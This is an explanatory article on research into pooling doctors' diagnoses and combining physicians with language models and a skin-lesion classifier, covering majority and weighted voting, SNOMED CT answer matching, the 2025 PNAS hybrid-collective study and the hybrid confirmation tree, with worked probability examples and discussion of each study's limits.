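# Human–AI collectives in medical diagnosis: research at the Max Planck Center for Adaptive Rationality

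## Pooling doctors' diagnoses, 2015 to 2023

In medical diagnosis, a human–AI collective is a group of doctors and AI systems whose separate diagnoses are combined into one answer by a fixed rule. The research began with people only. The Center for Adaptive Rationality, part of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, studies how people make decisions. Since 2015, Ralf Kurvers, Stefan Herzog and colleagues there have studied when the combined diagnoses of several doctors are better than a single diagnosis.

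The center's researchers began with mammograms and skin lesions, where the doctor chooses between two answers, and then moved to open-ended diagnosis, where the doctor can name any disease. In 2025 they reported that groups mixing physicians with large language models (AI systems that are trained on text and answer questions in words) were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. That result depends on methods and conditions the researchers had worked out by studying doctors.

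An independent judgment is a diagnosis someone makes without seeing anyone else's answer. Pooling means combining independent judgments into one answer by a fixed rule, without discussion. In nearly all the studies below, the doctors never met, and the researchers took diagnoses that individuals had already given, formed groups on a computer and calculated what each group would have answered.

### Why pooling works, and what limits it

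Suppose three radiologists read the same mammograms, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the group adopts the answer most of them gave (a majority vote), it is right whenever at least two of them are right. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.384. These add up to 0.896, so the group is right about 90% of the time.

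The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated. Doctors attend similar schools and look at the same image, and a tumour that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the others. Mistakes that doctors tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and pooling cannot cancel them. If one mammogram in ten misleads all three radiologists, their errors on the rest are independent, and each is still right 80% of the time overall, majority accuracy drops from 0.896 to about 0.869. Adding more radiologists of this kind cannot raise it above 0.9.

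In a 1985 analysis discussed in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Clemen and Winkler worked out how many fully independent experts would be worth as much as J experts whose numerical estimates have errors that all correlate with one another to the degree ρ. If the experts are equally good, the answer is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two. The formula doesn't apply exactly to diagnoses, because they aren't numbers, but it is still true that after the first few opinions, another from a doctor who tends to make the same errors adds very little.

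Errors are complementary when they fall on different cases or name different wrong answers, which gives one member of a group the chance to correct another. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is the separate result that a human–AI combination is more accurate than both the humans alone and the AI alone. Complementary errors contribute to this result, but a group can have many of them without achieving it. If a doctor and an AI system disagree and one of them is right, the rule for combining their answers still has to pick the right one, and a poor rule will often fail to do so.

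How impressive a pooled result is also depends on what it is compared with. The easiest standard to beat is the group's average member, which is a fair comparison for a patient who would otherwise see whichever doctor is on duty. The best member is a harder standard, and it matters wherever a hospital knows who its best diagnostician is and could send the case to that doctor. Once AI systems join the group, the AI alone becomes a standard too, since a hospital could use it without any doctor's vote. Reports of "better than individuals" often mean better than the average member, so it is worth checking which comparison was made.

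### When the group beats its best doctor

In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) tested three ways to pool radiologists' decisions in mammography screening, where each radiologist decides whether to call a patient back for more tests. The rules were a majority vote, a quorum (the group recalls the patient once a set number of radiologists want to) and a quorum with weighted votes. All three caught more cancers than single radiologists did and raised fewer false alarms. Improving both is notable because a lone radiologist can always catch more cancers by recalling more women, but doing so also raises more false alarms.

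The dataset held the readings of about a hundred radiologists, along with the patients' true health status. According to IGB, the freshwater-ecology institute in Berlin where Max Wolf works, five independent assessments were already enough to outperform the best physician in the group. (The institute is an odd home for a mammography study. In the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a 2016 press release, Wolf traced the approach to research on how animal groups such as fish swarms process information.)

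In 2016, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues examined whether it matters which doctors are grouped together in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, published in PNAS. They used two existing datasets, one on breast cancer and one on skin cancer, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. Because each patient's true condition was on record, they could calculate each doctor's accuracy, simulate groups of doctors and compare each group with its best member.

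The researchers tried two rules. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most doctors gave, and the choose-the-most-confident rule takes the diagnosis of the most confident doctor. The confidence rule can settle a disagreement between two doctors, where a majority vote ends in a tie. One application the researchers had in mind was the independent double reading of mammograms, in which two doctors usually read each image. The confidence rule only helps if the more confident doctor is more often right.

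Under both rules, the group beat its best member only if the members were similarly accurate. *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's release on the study, adds that this pattern held across different group sizes and for best members of different ability. When accuracy varied too much within a group, pooling produced worse diagnoses than the best doctor did alone, and Kurvers recommended relying on the best doctor in such groups.

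An example with three doctors shows why. If one doctor is right 90% of the time, the other two are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are again independent, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than the doctors' average of 70% but worse than the best doctor's 90%.

When the two weaker doctors overrule the best one, they are four times as likely to be wrong as right. They correct an error when the best doctor is wrong and both of them are right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. They overturn a correct answer when the best doctor is right and both of them are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. With three doctors at 0.8 each, overruling helps more often than it harms, since the other two correct a given doctor with probability 0.128 and mislead the group with probability 0.032.

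By the same calculation, if the best of three doctors is right 90% of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time for the majority to do better than the best doctor alone. If the best doctor is right 80% of the time, the other two must each be above about 67%. Adding more weak voters may not help. With one doctor at 90% and four at 60%, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, slightly less often than with only two at 60%. These thresholds show roughly how similar the doctors' accuracy must be, but they assume independent errors, and correlated errors would shift them.

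A vote that gives the stronger doctor more say can be more accurate than a simple majority vote. In the example above, though, the best weighting gives the strong doctor so much say that the other two never change the outcome. Weighting also requires knowing how accurate each doctor is. So does meeting the similarity condition, because somebody has to know the doctors' accuracy to assemble an evenly matched group.

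### Finding good doctors without a track record

In practice, doctors' accuracy is often unknown because many have no scored record of past diagnoses. At the end of its release, the institute said the next problem was to find out what information would let someone gauge a doctor's accuracy as quickly as possible.

In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to identify accurate doctors without knowing the true diagnoses, for decisions with two options. Doctors who agree more often with other doctors tend to be more accurate, so agreement can be used in place of a track record. For example, suppose a doctor's colleagues are each right 70% of the time and errors are independent. A doctor who is right 90% of the time will agree with a colleague in 66% of cases (63% where both are right and 3% where both are wrong). A doctor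 who is right 60% of the time will agree with a colleague in 54% of cases.

They backed this with a general mathematical argument and simulations, and tested it on breast and skin cancer diagnoses, geopolitical forecasts and a general knowledge task. The method is weak when most doctors are wrong about a kind of case. As the sums above show, agreeing with colleagues is then a sign of inaccuracy, and a doctor who alone is right will look like the least accurate. Correlated errors are also a problem, because doctors who share a blind spot will agree because of it, rather than because they are accurate.

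Pooling also improved accuracy outside cancer screening. Kurvers and four co-authors reported in 2018 that combining independent decisions made readings of X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine more accurate. In emergency medicine, Kämmer, Hautz and colleagues found in *The Potential of Collective Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (2017), which used the diagnoses of 285 medical students, that pooling five diagnoses raised accuracy by 22 percentage points.

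Diagnosis is messier in general practice, where doctors see almost every kind of condition. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, simulated groups of three to nine general practitioners, drawn from one set of 260 doctors and another of 30. The most common diagnosis in the group was right more often than the average practitioner was. This doesn't show that the group would have beaten its best member, which is a harder standard.

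### From yes or no to any disease

A radiologist deciding whether to recall a patient has two options, while a physician diagnosing a patient with fever and a cough has thousands of possible diagnoses and may write down the same disease in several ways. This changes the problem of pooling in two respects, one of them helpful.

The helpful one is that wrong answers can be split among many diseases. If two doctors are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they have given the same answer, and their votes add up. When doctors can name any disease, two who are wrong may well name different ones. The correct diagnosis can then win with far less than half the votes. For example, four doctors out of ten who agree on it will outvote six who each name a different wrong one. Groups can therefore do well on cases that most of their members get wrong, which is impossible in a majority vote between two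 options.

The difficulty is in the counting. Before any rule can add up votes, someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

Most of the work on this problem has used data from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where physicians and medical students practise on teaching cases. Clinicians write up cases from their own practice as short vignettes with symptoms, history and test results. Other users go through the findings and submit a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses ranked from most to least likely. They see the correct answer only after submitting. Although the platform wasn't built for pooling diagnoses, it has collected many independent judgments on cases with a known answer.

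Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, took all 1,572 cases from a period of about two and a half years that at least ten people had attempted, and sampled ten attempts per case. They compared each answer by hand with the diagnosis the case's author had in mind. This required judgment about, for example, whether "adenoma parathyroid" is the same answer as "hyperparathyroidism". Two of the researchers scored sets of 100 test cases to refine their guidelines and reached good but imperfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give). One of them, a physician trained in internal medicine, then scored the whole sample.

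To pool the lists, they gave each person's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's weights across the group. Their main measure was top-3 accuracy. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list.

Individuals reached a diagnostic accuracy of 62.5%. Groups of two did 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five did 17.8 points better, and groups of nine reached 85.6%. The gain for groups of nine ranged from about 17 points on cases of abdominal pain to about 30 on cases of fever.

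Longer lists can't be the main reason groups beat individuals on the top-3 measure. They might explain some of the gap, because users could submit a single diagnosis, giving them one chance of being right, while a group's list offered three. But in the strictest version Barnett and colleagues ran, each person contributed only their first diagnosis and only the group's first answer counted, and groups of nine still led individuals by 19.7 points.

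They also compared groups with specialists, which comes closer to the best-member standard than a comparison with the average user. Specialists working on cases in their own field, such as cardiologists on heart cases, scored 66.3%. Groups of two people from outside the field scored 77.7%, and groups of nine scored 85.5%. However, specialists on this platform did only slightly better than users from other specialties, who scored 63.9% alone. Specialty is a rough guide to who is best at a given case, so the comparison does not show whether the groups would have beaten their most accurate member.

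The Hospitalist's *Unpacking misdiagnosis* also cautions that almost 80% of the users were trainees and that one of the researchers held a paid role at Human Dx.

### Letting software match the answers

Hand matching was laborious, but a more serious flaw was that it gave the correct answer an unfair advantage, as Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*. The 2019 team had matched answers only against the correct diagnosis, so different names for the right disease counted as one answer, while different names for the same wrong disease counted separately. If three doctors wrongly suspected a heart attack and wrote "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI", their votes would be split among three diagnoses. The scorer also knew the correct answer while scoring, and the method can't be used for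 a real patient whose diagnosis nobody knows yet.

In the 2023 paper, software replaced the human scorer. The word "hybrid" in the title refers to combining people's diagnoses with automated processing of medical knowledge; no AI system made its own diagnosis.

The software first removes filler words from each answer, turns British spellings into American ones and plurals into singulars, and identifies acronyms. It then looks up the cleaned answer in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that covers more than 78,000 diseases. Every concept has an identification number and a list of synonyms, so "obstructive sleep apnea" and "OSA" lead to the same number. Only an exact match counts, so the software treats plain "sleep apnea", which has a different number, as a different diagnosis.

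The software then gives each diagnosis a score of 1 divided by its rank on the doctor's list and adds up the scores for each concept, all without using the correct answer. In the paper's example, three users diagnose a patient who has obstructive sleep apnea. One lists it second, for a score of 1/2. Another gives it as the only diagnosis, under a slightly different name, for a score of 1. The third doesn't list it. Its total of 1.5 is the highest of any concept, so sleep apnea goes to the top of the group's list.

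Kurvers and colleagues started from the same 1,572 cases, of which they could use 1,333, and tested every possible group of one to ten people on each usable case. Top-3 accuracy rose from 46% for one diagnostician to 76% for ten. The gain appeared across medical specialties and for students, residents and senior physicians. The exact scoring formula mattered little, as long as it gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses. Dividing by the square of the rank also worked well. Counting every listed diagnosis equally did worse, because people's first choices were correct much more often than their later ones.

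Individuals scored 46% here and 62.5% in the hand-scored study, although both drew on the same pool of cases, probably because the software matched answers more strictly. A human scorer can accept a near miss, and in 2019 an answer also counted if it matched one of the alternatives on the case author's own list. The software accepts neither. When Kurvers and colleagues also accepted concepts one step broader or narrower than the correct one, accuracy rose substantially for every group size. The absolute percentages therefore depend as much on the scoring as on the doctors. The gain from pooling differed less between the two studies. It was 23 points with hand scoring and groups of nine, and 30 points with software and groups of ten.

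The researchers also left out 239 of the 1,572 cases because the correct diagnosis had no exact match in SNOMED CT. On the remaining cases, they discarded about one in seven of the users' diagnoses for the same reason. It's hard to say whether discarding these answers raised or lowered the score. Some were presumably correct but unusually worded, so losing them lowers it, while losing wrong answers removes competitors of the right diagnosis. A clinic using the method would also see patients like those in the excluded cases, and the 76% doesn't cover them.

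The cases are also not representative of the patients doctors see. An expert panel at Human Dx reviews each case before publication, and the platform may remove a case if many users flag it as unclear or poor. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that this may have filtered out very difficult or rare cases. The users also read a summary written by another clinician who already knew the diagnosis, whereas a doctor with a real patient must first decide which questions to ask and which tests to order.

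## Combining physicians with language models, 2024 to 2025

Software that can merge the diagnoses of different doctors can also merge those of language models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues added five models to groups of physicians in *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, a preprint posted in June 2024. They published the final version in PNAS a year later as *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). Kurvers and Herzog jointly supervised the work.

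As in most of the earlier studies, the researchers simulated the groups on a computer, including the mixed groups, which they call hybrid collectives. Human Dx already had the physicians' answers on file. The physicians and the models had no access to each other's answers.

The data included 2,133 text vignettes and 40,762 differential diagnoses from 3,669 physicians, or about 19 diagnoses per case. Of the physicians, 59% were residents, who are still in training, and 37% were senior doctors. The researchers treated them as one category because their scores were similar. They could form groups of up to five physicians for the 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had diagnosed.

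The five models were Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The newest date from early 2024, so their scores are out of date. Each model received the same vignettes as the physicians. In one, a 40-year-old woman has had worsening chest pain for two weeks, with a cough, fever and shortness of breath. The notes also include recent construction in Ohio, wheezing and a normal X-ray.

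The researchers asked each model for a ranked list of the five most probable diagnoses, using 16 versions of the instructions. Accuracy varied between versions. In the preprint's tables, Claude 3 Opus's first diagnosis was right in 44% of cases with a basic instruction and 49% with five solved examples added.

Six members of the team had already pooled models without physicians in *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), which used 200 of the vignettes from Barnett and colleagues' study. The new study had more than ten times as many cases and included physicians as well as models.

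### Turning separate answers into one list

The 2023 software discarded any diagnosis without an exact counterpart in the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT. On the new data, that method failed to match 16% of the physicians' diagnoses, 22% of the models' and 10% of the correct answers. To match the rest, Zöller and colleagues used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The software compared each unmatched diagnosis with every term in SNOMED CT and picked the closest. For example, it matched "Chlamydia infection" to "Chlamydial infection (disorder)".

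With the new method, every answer counted and no case had to be dropped. The drawback is that the software always picks a nearest term, even if none is right. As a check, the researchers ran the new method on the diagnoses that the old one had already matched, and the two agreed 99.4% of the time. Those diagnoses were easier to match because their wording was already in the vocabulary, so the check is weaker evidence about the unusual wordings that needed the new method.

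As before, a diagnosis scores 1 divided by its rank on a member's list, but the software now multiplies this score by the member's weight. Suppose a model has a weight of 3 and two physicians have a weight of 2 each. The model puts pneumonia first and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, second. One physician lists only histoplasmosis. The other puts bronchitis first and histoplasmosis third. Histoplasmosis ranks first with a score of 3/2 + 2 + 2/3, or about 4.2, although only one member put it first. Pneumonia scores 3 and bronchitis scores 2.

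The weights matter because the center's 2016 work had shown that equal votes do badly when members differ a lot in accuracy. To learn them, the researchers used cases with known answers. Every member starts with a weight of 1, and on each training case the weight grows by

s(n − Σs)/n

where s is the member's own score on the case, n is the number of members and Σs is the sum of all their scores. For top-k accuracy, the score is 1 if the correct diagnosis is among the member's first k and 0 otherwise. In a group of three, a member who alone is right gains 2/3. If two are right, each gains 1/3, and if all three are right, nobody gains anything. A member therefore earns most by being right when the others are wrong. In a group of two, only the cases that one member gets right alone make any difference.

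Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared a single weight, because many of them had diagnosed few or none of the training cases. The method therefore can't give the best physician in a group more weight than the worst.

The researchers used one fifth of the cases to choose the instructions and learn the weights, and the other four fifths to test the result. They used each fifth in turn as the training set, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the results. Groups pooled with equal weights usually did somewhat worse than those with learned weights, but they still generally beat single models and single physicians. This matters because a hospital might have no record of past accuracy from which to learn weights.

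### What the groups achieved

In the preprint, Zöller and colleagues reported these accuracies for the models without physicians. The mean reciprocal rank gives a case 1 point if the correct diagnosis comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it isn't in the first five.

| | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 0.553 |
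| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 0.514 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 51.9% | 55.4% | 0.464 |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 0.456 |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 39.2% | 44.8% | 0.317 |
| All five pooled | 48.2% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 0.569 |

Pooling the models raised top-5 accuracy by almost 7 points over Claude 3 Opus alone but did not improve top-1 accuracy. Most of the gain came from adding GPT-4, which brought top-5 accuracy to 69.8%. The other three models added only 2 points.

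The five-model group outperformed 85% of the 1,997 physicians who had diagnosed at least five cases. The group won a case if it ranked the correct diagnosis higher than the physician did, and it outperformed a physician if it won more cases than it lost, even by one. Many cases were ties. Including physicians who tied with the group overall, it matched or outperformed 93%.

A single physician listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, but the combined list from five physicians had it in the top five in 78%. That is higher than the 71.8% for the five pooled models, although the two figures may come from slightly different sets of cases.

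The hybrid collectives did better still. Adding one physician improved each of the five models and the five-model group. Adding a model also helped both single physicians and groups of physicians. Even Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average physician, generally brought a slight improvement.

Larger groups tend to be more accurate no matter who joins, so the researchers also compared groups of equal size. Replacing one physician with Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 made the group more accurate. Replacing one physician with the five-model group did too, but that comparison was less fair because the five models' pooled answers counted as one member.

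The study's results showed complementarity, since the combination beat both the AI alone and the same number of physicians without AI. However, the study compared the combination with an average physician or a pooled group, not with the best physician in each group.

The pattern held in the five most common specialties, including cardiology and neurology, and for medical students, whose diagnoses the researchers analysed separately. Groups of students and models beat single physicians and even some groups of physicians. The researchers think such groups could be useful in places with few experts.

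### Why a weaker physician can help a stronger model

Adding one physician helped even the four models, out of five, that were more accurate than the average physician. Zöller and colleagues attribute this to physicians and models missing different cases.

The models omitted the correct diagnosis from their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and most often ranked it first. Single physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and a model listed it in 31% to 51% of those.

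For the best model, these ranges imply that both lists contained the correct diagnosis in roughly 41% of all cases, only the model's in 25%, only the physician's in 10% and neither in 24%. A perfect rule for combining the two lists would find the correct diagnosis in about 76% of cases, compared with 66% for the model alone. No real rule is perfect, because the two lists together can contain up to ten diagnoses and only five count.

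The scoring rule helps preserve the physician's 10%. With the split above, the model would have about two and a half times the physician's weight. If their lists don't overlap, the physician's first choice then ranks third in the combined list, behind the model's first two choices, which is high enough to count toward top-3 and top-5 accuracy.

Changing the first answer is harder. When the model has the larger weight, its first choice always outscores a diagnosis that only the physician lists. The physician can still move a diagnosis that the model ranked lower into first place. A physician who ranks the model's second choice first needs more than half the model's weight to move it to the top, assuming the physician doesn't also list the model's first choice.

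When a model missed the correct diagnosis, a pooled group of five physicians had it in 55% to 65% of cases. The group missed the diagnosis in 22% of all cases, and a model had it in only 17% to 32% of those. With the best model, the group supplied a diagnosis the model had missed in about 19% of all cases, and the model supplied one the group had missed in about 7%. The best model helped a single physician much more often, supplying a diagnosis the physician had missed in 25% of all cases.

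The models agreed with one another on the first diagnosis more often than with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both answers were wrong. A physician is therefore less likely than a second model to support a model's wrong diagnosis.

Newer models still share mistakes, at least in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong options, so models would probably agree on a wrong answer less often when they can name any disease.

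### The effect of longer lists

Some of the models' advantage on the top-5 measure may come from giving more answers. A physician could submit a single diagnosis, while a model could use all five places. In the earlier sample that Kurvers and colleagues analysed, which included students, users gave about 3.6 diagnoses per case. If the physicians here gave a similar number, asking them for five per case would probably have reduced the share of cases they missed to below 49%.

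The models didn't necessarily give five either, since the prompt in the preprint set "a maximum of 5 answers". Llama 2's results suggest that list length can affect top-5 accuracy. Adding the five solved examples to a basic instruction left its top-1 accuracy at about 23%, but its top-5 accuracy fell from 45% to 34%. That would happen if the examples led it to write shorter lists.

Top-1 accuracy mostly avoids this problem because only the first answer counts, and adding Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 was better than adding another physician on that measure too. Longer lists also can't explain why a single physician put the correct diagnosis first in 20% to 26% of the cases a model missed. List length therefore casts doubt on the size of the models' lead over single physicians more than on whether physicians and models complement each other.

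### Selected cases and restricted data

The Human Dx editors may choose cases for their teaching value and their interest to users. According to the 2023 study, very difficult or rare cases might be missing, and in the PNAS version Zöller and colleagues added that common and straightforward ones may also be scarce. That scarcity could explain why physicians did worse on the platform than studies of real clinics would suggest. Zöller and colleagues conclude that the gains from pooling are probably an upper bound on what a clinic could expect. This seems right, since pooling can't correct many errors where doctors make few.

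The researchers did not examine whether a better list of diagnoses would lead to better treatment, and a physician who received the list might ignore it or trust it too much. They also did not test fairness. They cite evidence that language models repeat false race-based ideas about medicine, and they leave open whether adding physicians would reduce such biases or reinforce those that physicians and models share.

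Eight of the 13 authors have or had ties to Human Dx. Irving Lin and Jayanth Komarneni co-founded the company and have a financial interest in it, three others are consultants, and three are former employees. The company also controls the data. Academic researchers can request the full dataset only to verify the published results, and they may not train models on it. These restrictions protect the privacy of patients and physicians and keep the cases out of future models' training data. They also make it hard for outsiders to repeat the study with newer models, which would be a useful follow-up.

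### HACID and the public claims

The study was part of HACID, a project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Vito Trianni of ISTC-CNR, an Italian research institute, coordinated the project, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025 according to the institute. HACID aimed to support decisions on open-ended problems, with medical diagnosis and adaptation to climate change as its two test cases. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the original plan was to pool experts' advice and expand it with suggestions from a machine.

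Much of the project's work went into knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and the relations between them. One link in the medical graph, for instance, records that Legionella bacteria cause Legionnaires' disease. For medicine, the team could adapt an existing vocabulary, SNOMED CT. Climate services had no comparable vocabulary, so the team designed one with experts in the field.

In CORDIS's *Hybrid collective intelligence*, Trianni described the medical result as a team of experts working together with AI to produce "a real synergy that exceeds the performance of either agent acting alone". In the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, Zöller said that "cooperation between humans and AI models has great potential to improve patient safety". The study tested a formula for combining physicians' and models' answers to written cases.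 The results support Trianni's claim about performance, but both comments refer to people and AI working together, which the study did not test.

The release is imprecise in two other places. It gives 85% as the average for "the AI collectives", but that figure is for the five-model group, which scored highest. It also states that the advantage of hybrid groups holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions, but every case in the study was open-ended, so the study could not compare the two. The release does state the main limits clearly, including that the cases were text vignettes and that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the best treatment.

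### Whether the models' flaws are permanent

Zöller and colleagues also argue more broadly for keeping humans involved, because language models hallucinate (present false information as fact), lack common sense and are biased. The researchers suggest that these flaws may be inherent, in which case better designs, more data or more human feedback might not remove them.

The study can't settle this because it measured diagnostic accuracy rather than hallucination or bias, and it tested one version of each model. It does show that accuracy can differ greatly between models. Llama 2's first diagnosis was correct in 23% of cases, compared with 49% for Claude 3 Opus. Physicians helped the worst model most and the best model least.

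When the paper appeared in PNAS, even the newest of the five models was more than a year old. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), an AI system called Doctorina gave the right first diagnosis in 82% of 150 primary care cases. Even if such a system's remaining errors are permanent, a physician could still improve on it, but only by being right often enough in the other 18% of cases.

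## Calling a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI

Weighted pooling, the method of the 2025 study, works best with several doctors on each case and past cases from which to learn the weights, but a hospital may have neither. Berger, Analytis, Kurvers and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler rule in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The rule needs no record of any doctor's accuracy and usually needs only one doctor per case.

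The rule is for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is benign or a melanoma. A doctor and an AI system judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second doctor decides. The result is always the same as a majority vote among two doctors and the AI system, but the second doctor sees only the disputed cases.

Berger and colleagues think the tree might also work for open-ended diagnosis, though they did not test it. There, the second doctor might name a disease that neither the first doctor nor the AI had suggested, leaving the final answer with only one vote.

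### When the tree beats the machine

Let h be the probability that a doctor is right and m the probability that the machine is right. If all doctors are equally accurate and all errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The first term covers the cases in which the first doctor and the machine are both right. In the second term the machine is wrong and both doctors are right, and in the third the first doctor is wrong but the machine and the second doctor are right. The average number of doctors per case is

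2 − [hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)]

The part in square brackets is the probability that the first doctor and the AI agree, whether they are right or wrong, in which case no second doctor is called.

If doctors are right 80% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, which is better than the machine alone or a majority vote of three such doctors (89.6%). The tree needs 1.26 doctors per case on average, while the majority vote needs 2.32, even if the third doctor gives an opinion only when the first two disagree. However, if the machine is right 97% of the time, it does better alone, because the tree reaches only 95.0%.

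Setting the tree's accuracy equal to m gives the point at which the machine overtakes it. This is a derivation from the paper's formula:

m = h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

For doctors who are right 80% of the time, the break-even point is a machine accuracy of about 94%. The tree changes the machine's answer only when both doctors contradict it. Two such doctors are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 16 times out of 17. If the machine is right more often than that, overruling it does more harm than good. Even with a perfect machine, the tree would be right in only 96% of cases, because the two doctors would wrongly overrule the machine in the other 4%.

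The break-even point rises quickly with the doctors' skill, from 0.84 for doctors who are right 70% of the time to 0.99 for those who are right 90% of the time. This fits the earlier finding of *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) that the tree could beat both the algorithm and an all-human version of the tree when the people in it were high performers, because skilled people disagreed with the algorithm on the right cases. But identifying high performers requires the records that the tree was meant to make unnecessary.

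### What correlated errors do to the break-even point

Errors are rarely independent, so Berger and colleagues also modelled correlated errors. In their model, the second doctor and the AI each have their own probability of copying the first doctor's answer, and otherwise decide independently. They express the resulting correlation as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for independent decisions.

With independent errors and doctors whose accuracy is 0.8, the tree beats both the machine and the three-doctor majority when the machine's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.94. If kappa is 0.5 both between doctors and between doctor and machine, their formulas give a range of about 0.80 to 0.83. The range shrinks because agreement between two doctors is weaker evidence when one tends to repeat the other's mistakes, and because doctors who share the machine's mistakes are less often right when it is wrong. When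 both correlations are very high, the tree does not beat both the machine and the majority at any machine accuracy.

If only the doctors' errors are correlated, again at 0.5, the range moves down instead, to between 0.65 and 0.86. The machine becomes more accurate than the tree at a lower threshold, but even a machine somewhat worse than the doctors can now improve on a majority vote, because the three doctors tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

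### Six sets of past decisions

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two of skin images, one of deepfake videos, one of predictions about whether defendants would be rearrested, and two of geopolitical forecasts. Each skin set had 100 images, 20 of them showing melanomas. One set was taken with a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 157 dermatologists had judged every image. The other was taken with ordinary cameras, and 145 dermatologists had judged the images. Laboratory examination of the tissue had established the true diagnoses.

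To get the AI's answers for the skin images, the researchers trained a neural network on more than 58,000 other images. They then combined its answers with those of every possible pair of dermatologists, in both orders, and calculated how often the tree would have been right.

The tree was more accurate than a majority vote of three dermatologists, by 10.4 percentage points on the dermoscopic images and 8.5 points on the ordinary photographs. The smallest gain in the six sets was 2.3 points, for predicting rearrest. The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote that skipped the third person when the first two agreed.

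In all six sets, though, the tree was less accurate than the machine alone. An earlier conference paper, *Confirmation trees* (Andersen, Analytis and colleagues, 2023), reported that the method outperformed both experts and algorithms at diagnosing skin lesions, but the 2026 results do not support that for either skin set. In five of the six sets, people's decisions were more closely correlated with one another's than with the machine's, which should favour the tree over a majority vote. But given the measured correlations, the machine was past the break-even point in every set.

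The tree therefore did not achieve complementarity, and its lead over human groups probably came more from the machine's accuracy than from the method of combining votes. The tree beat even majority votes of 15 people, which would be surprising if the machine had been only about as accurate as one of them.

### Trading missed cancers against false alarms

The machine in the skin test gives each image a probability of melanoma, and someone has to choose the threshold above which this counts as a melanoma diagnosis. With a lower threshold, the machine misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms. The tree's final diagnoses change in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

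Suppose each doctor catches 80% of melanomas and wrongly flags 20% of benign lesions, with independent errors. At a threshold of zero, the machine flags every lesion, so one doctor saying "melanoma" is enough. The tree then catches 96% of melanomas but also flags 36% of benign lesions. If the threshold is so high that the machine flags nothing, both doctors must say "melanoma", and the tree catches 64% of melanomas and flags 4% of benign lesions. With a machine that catches 90% of melanomas and flags 20% of benign lesions, the tree would catch about 93% of melanomas and flag about 10% of benign lesions.

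A majority vote of doctors has no adjustable threshold. In each of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found at least one threshold at which the tree produced more correct detections and fewer false alarms than the majority vote.

The main accuracy results use the threshold that made the tree right most often, which counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, a trade-off few skin clinics would accept. With 80 benign images out of 100, answering "benign" every time would score 80%. The 10.4-point gain is real, but it doesn't show how many more melanomas the tree would catch at a threshold a clinic would choose.

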